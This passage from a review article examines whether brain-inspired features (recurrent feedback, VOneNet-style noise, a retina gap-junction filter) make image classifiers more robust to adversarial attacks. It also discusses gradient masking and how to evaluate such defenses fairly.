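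All the attacks were also targeted, so they succeeded only if the network gave one particular wrong answer. As the panda photograph showed, a network can resist an attack aimed at one class even when a much smaller change to the picture would cause a different error.

### What helps in noise may not help against attack

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, used nearly the same equation but trained the coefficients for each kind and level of noise. In a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, stronger noise led to larger weights on both feedback and the error-correction term (multiplied by α).

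The recurrent network did better on noisy pictures than four feedforward networks, including one with more layers and two with more weights per layer. This is some evidence that its advantage doesn't come from depth or size. But the researchers tuned the recurrent network's coefficients on noisy pictures, while they trained the feedforward networks only on clean ones. Tuning even a few coefficients this way could give the recurrent network an advantage.

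They attacked only this small network, using targeted l-infinity attacks, including PGD. They first unrolled it for ten steps, which should let the gradient pass through all of them. They measured the median size of the change needed to fool each version of the network, rather than setting a fixed budget.

Fooling the versions with strong feedback took larger changes to the image than fooling the feedforward version. A version with error correction but no feedback also repeated its computation and did no better than the feedforward one, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. Adding error correction to a version with feedback made it slightly easier to attack.

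Error correction therefore seems to help against noise but hurt under attack, even in the same small network. Alamia and colleagues suggest that it amplifies the attacker's change, which the feedback never learned to handle. They chose the coefficients for the attack tests by hand, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. They also didn't attack the deeper feedforward network, which might have resisted just as well.

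### Is it feedback or repetition?

*Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) includes a better test of whether feedback matters. Its networks run for five steps, and at each step the first layer receives the picture and a signal from the end of the network. For comparison, Calhas and Oliveira set the feedback signal to zero after the first step but kept the same number of steps, weights and calculations.

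This comparison used medical images of the retina with eight kinds of corruption. The full network, which has feedback, did better than the repeated network without feedback on seven of the eight. The average area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.683 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 0.688 for the repeated network without feedback and 0.697 for the full network. About a third of the improvement came without feedback. Under Gaussian noise, the full network scored 0.691, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.701.

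In a separate experiment on small ImageNet pictures, which network looked more robust depended on the score used. Without noise, the feedback network was 41.8% accurate and the feedforward network 36.3%. In the strongest noise, they were 27.8% and 26.0% accurate. The feedback network was more accurate throughout, but it kept only 66% of its noise-free accuracy, while the feedforward network kept 72%. These networks also trained on noisy pictures, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they handle unfamiliar damage.

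Calhas and Oliveira didn't attack any of their networks, so repeating their comparison under adversarial attack would be a useful next experiment. If the full network resisted attack better than the version without feedback, extra steps and weights could not explain the difference. The attacks would need to pass gradients through all five steps and include budgets small enough that both networks still get some answers right.

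### Copying the brain's noise

Recurrence is only one of the brain's features that researchers have tried to copy. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, observed that networks with internal responses more like those in primate V1 were also harder to attack. This led them to build VOneNets, which start with a fixed model of V1 and continue as an ordinary network. The model contains filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and directions, two kinds of simulated cell, and random noise in the cells' responses. (A version described in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) leaves out the noise.)

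Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) examined why VOneNets seem to resist attack in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. In an adversarially trained network, pictures that differ only slightly still produce similar responses in later layers. In a VOneNet, those responses spread out, but noise also spreads out the responses to the clean picture. If an attack is small enough, its effect falls within the range the noise already produces.

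The biological details of the noise seem to matter less than its presence. V1 neurons vary more when they respond more strongly, and the original VOneNet copied this. A version with plain Gaussian noise did about as well as the original, both on clean pictures and under attack. Noise also made a speech-recognition network harder to attack, and a moderate amount worked best.

A VOneNet adds noise, as randomized smoothing does, but it has no comparable robustness guarantee. This is because it adds the noise inside the network and normally processes the image once, instead of taking a majority vote over many noisy copies.

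Random responses also make gradients less reliable, which can weaken an attack without removing any errors. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.1 on average, but noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 1. An l-infinity attack needs only the sign of the gradient, and a single measurement gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements raises this to 84%, and averaging 1,000 to 99.9%. A fair attack on a random network should therefore average the gradient over the noise. Dapello and colleagues did this when they measured the robustness of their new random networks.

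In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested noise that was correlated between units, as it is in the brain. They first measured how a kind of attack or image damage changed activity in one layer of a small network. They then added random noise that varied most in the directions of those changes and retrained the later layers on clean pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing.

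The table gives accuracy in percent. In each row, the researchers shaped the correlated noise using the same kind of change as in the test. AutoPGD and Square Attack, both part of AutoAttack, each had an l-infinity budget of 0.16 here, or about 41/255.

| Change to the picture | No noise | Uncorrelated noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Square Attack | 6 | 59 | 75 |
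| Motion blur | 30 | 29 | 64 |
| Black square | 46 | 44 | 78 |
| Low contrast | 23 | 16 | 49 |
| Gaussian noise | 59 | 62 | 82 |

The improvement from 0% to 33% under AutoPGD is large, but Preble and colleagues don't report averaging the gradients over the noise. AutoPGD still did much more damage than Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so its gradients were of some use. Averaging them could have strengthened the attack, so the true robustness may be lower than 33%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, adversarial training gave 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

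Preble and colleagues also tested whether noise shaped for one kind of change would help with another. Noise shaped using pictures with Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as noise shaped using the attacks themselves. Noise shaped using most other kinds of damage, including motion blur and black squares, gave little or no protection against attacks and did little for other natural damage. This agrees with the geometric argument that Gaussian noise is more closely linked to attacks than other degradations are.

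The best amount of noise also differed between adversarial attacks and motion blur. Increasing the noise raised accuracy under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.1 from 45% to 55%, but lowered accuracy on motion blur from 70% to 64%. Tuning the noise for motion blur would therefore make this network easier to attack.

### The retina's hidden gradient

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a defense from a simple model of the retina. Gap junctions are electrical links between neighbouring cells. In the model, each pixel controls one simulated cell, and current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages:

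current from cell j to cell i = g · (V_j − V_i)

Here V_i and V_j are the voltages of the two cells, and g is the strength of the link. The current pulls neighbouring voltages together, so the model smooths the picture. The model runs for a simulated 300 milliseconds, and an ordinary network then classifies the picture formed by the cells' peak voltages. The sideways links between cells make the filter recurrent, although its weights are fixed.

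In the first results, a ResNet-50 with the filter was 47.5% accurate on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Its accuracy rose to 83.1% after training with random black and white pixels. That is higher than any CIFAR-10 model scored in Bunzel's survey, although those models faced the stronger AutoAttack.

This noise-trained network was less accurate under a single-step attack of size 0.015 (75.7%) than under PGD (83.1%), although PGD took 30 steps and had twice the budget. The stronger attack should have done more damage, so the gradients it followed were probably misleading.

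The attacker had calculated those gradients without including the filter. Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as an unrolled 600-layer network and passed the gradients through all of it. The attacks now succeeded, and the filter's benefit disappeared. The first attacks had missed nearby errors that already existed.

Yue and colleagues accept that the filter probably hides the gradient, but they suggest that this could still protect the brain, because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. This argument doesn't work against an attacker who has a model of the retina, because the attacker can calculate the gradient on a computer and show the person only the finished picture. The gradient doesn't have to travel back through the person's eye.

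### Are more brain-like models harder to attack?

If copying the brain generally made networks robust, one might expect more brain-like models to resist attack better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using 118 models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with brain recordings and human behaviour. They attacked the models with AutoAttack at l-infinity budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are much smaller than usual and so reduce the floor effect.

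A model's average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest attack budget and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness at larger ones. Performance on ordinary engineering tests explained more, up to 27%, though part of that may reflect clean accuracy.

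Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. These included similarity to V1 and V2 responses to textures, and tests of whether a model classifies by shape or texture. They may point to useful properties, but with 106 benchmarks, some strong correlations could arise by chance. The experiments on spatial frequency also showed that even a correlation near 1 needn't reflect a cause.

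The survey left out all seven VOneNets in the library because AutoAttack would not run on them, so it has no results for the best-known attempt to gain robustness by copying V1. Hoak and colleagues attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these networks' robustness. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a failed evaluation doesn't show how robust a network is. Attacks that average gradients or use only the network's outputs could still test it.

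Robust models aren't necessarily brain-like either. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers matched people only at chance level. In their study, 60 people chose between two classifiers' answers across 1,008 pictures, and the four classifiers scored between 48.6% and 51.3%. The pictures weren't just too ambiguous to classify, since the majority answer of other people predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

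The pictures are designed so that the two classifiers in a pair never give the same answer. This limits how well both can do, but it doesn't force every classifier down to 50%. In a simulation, a classifier that judged the pictures as people do would have matched individual choices about 86% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust models did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures, and the test pictures could lie well outside that range. A network can therefore become robust to small changes without learning to classify pictures outside that range as people do.

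### Where biology can help

Biology can still suggest defenses worth testing. Researchers developed VOneNets after observing that robust networks had more V1-like responses, and then found by studying VOneNets that noise was an important ingredient. The noise helped even when it didn't have the exact form found in neurons. An engineer can use an idea like this without showing that the brain resists attacks, as long as the resulting network passes the usual tests.

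Researchers can also use artificial networks to come up with experiments on brains. In the deeper networks that Alamia and colleagues tested, feedback had the most weight in early layers. The team proposes recording feedback signals at different stages of the visual system to see whether early areas also benefit most from feedback when a picture is noisy. This experiment could help establish whether the networks and the brain do similar computations. The assumption that they do is one of the weakest parts of the case for copying recurrence.

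If predictive feedback does improve accuracy in noise, randomized smoothing could turn that improvement into a guarantee by using a network with feedback as its base classifier. Suppose feedback raised the share of noisy copies of a picture that the network classifies correctly from 90% to 93%, with σ = 0.5 on the ordinary pixel scale. The guaranteed l2 distance would rise from 0.64 to 0.74. Choksi and colleagues didn't try this, and running 15 feedback steps on each of 100,000 noisy copies would make a slow procedure much slower. But the guarantee would depend only on how the network classified the noisy copies, so it would hold whether or not the network worked like a brain.
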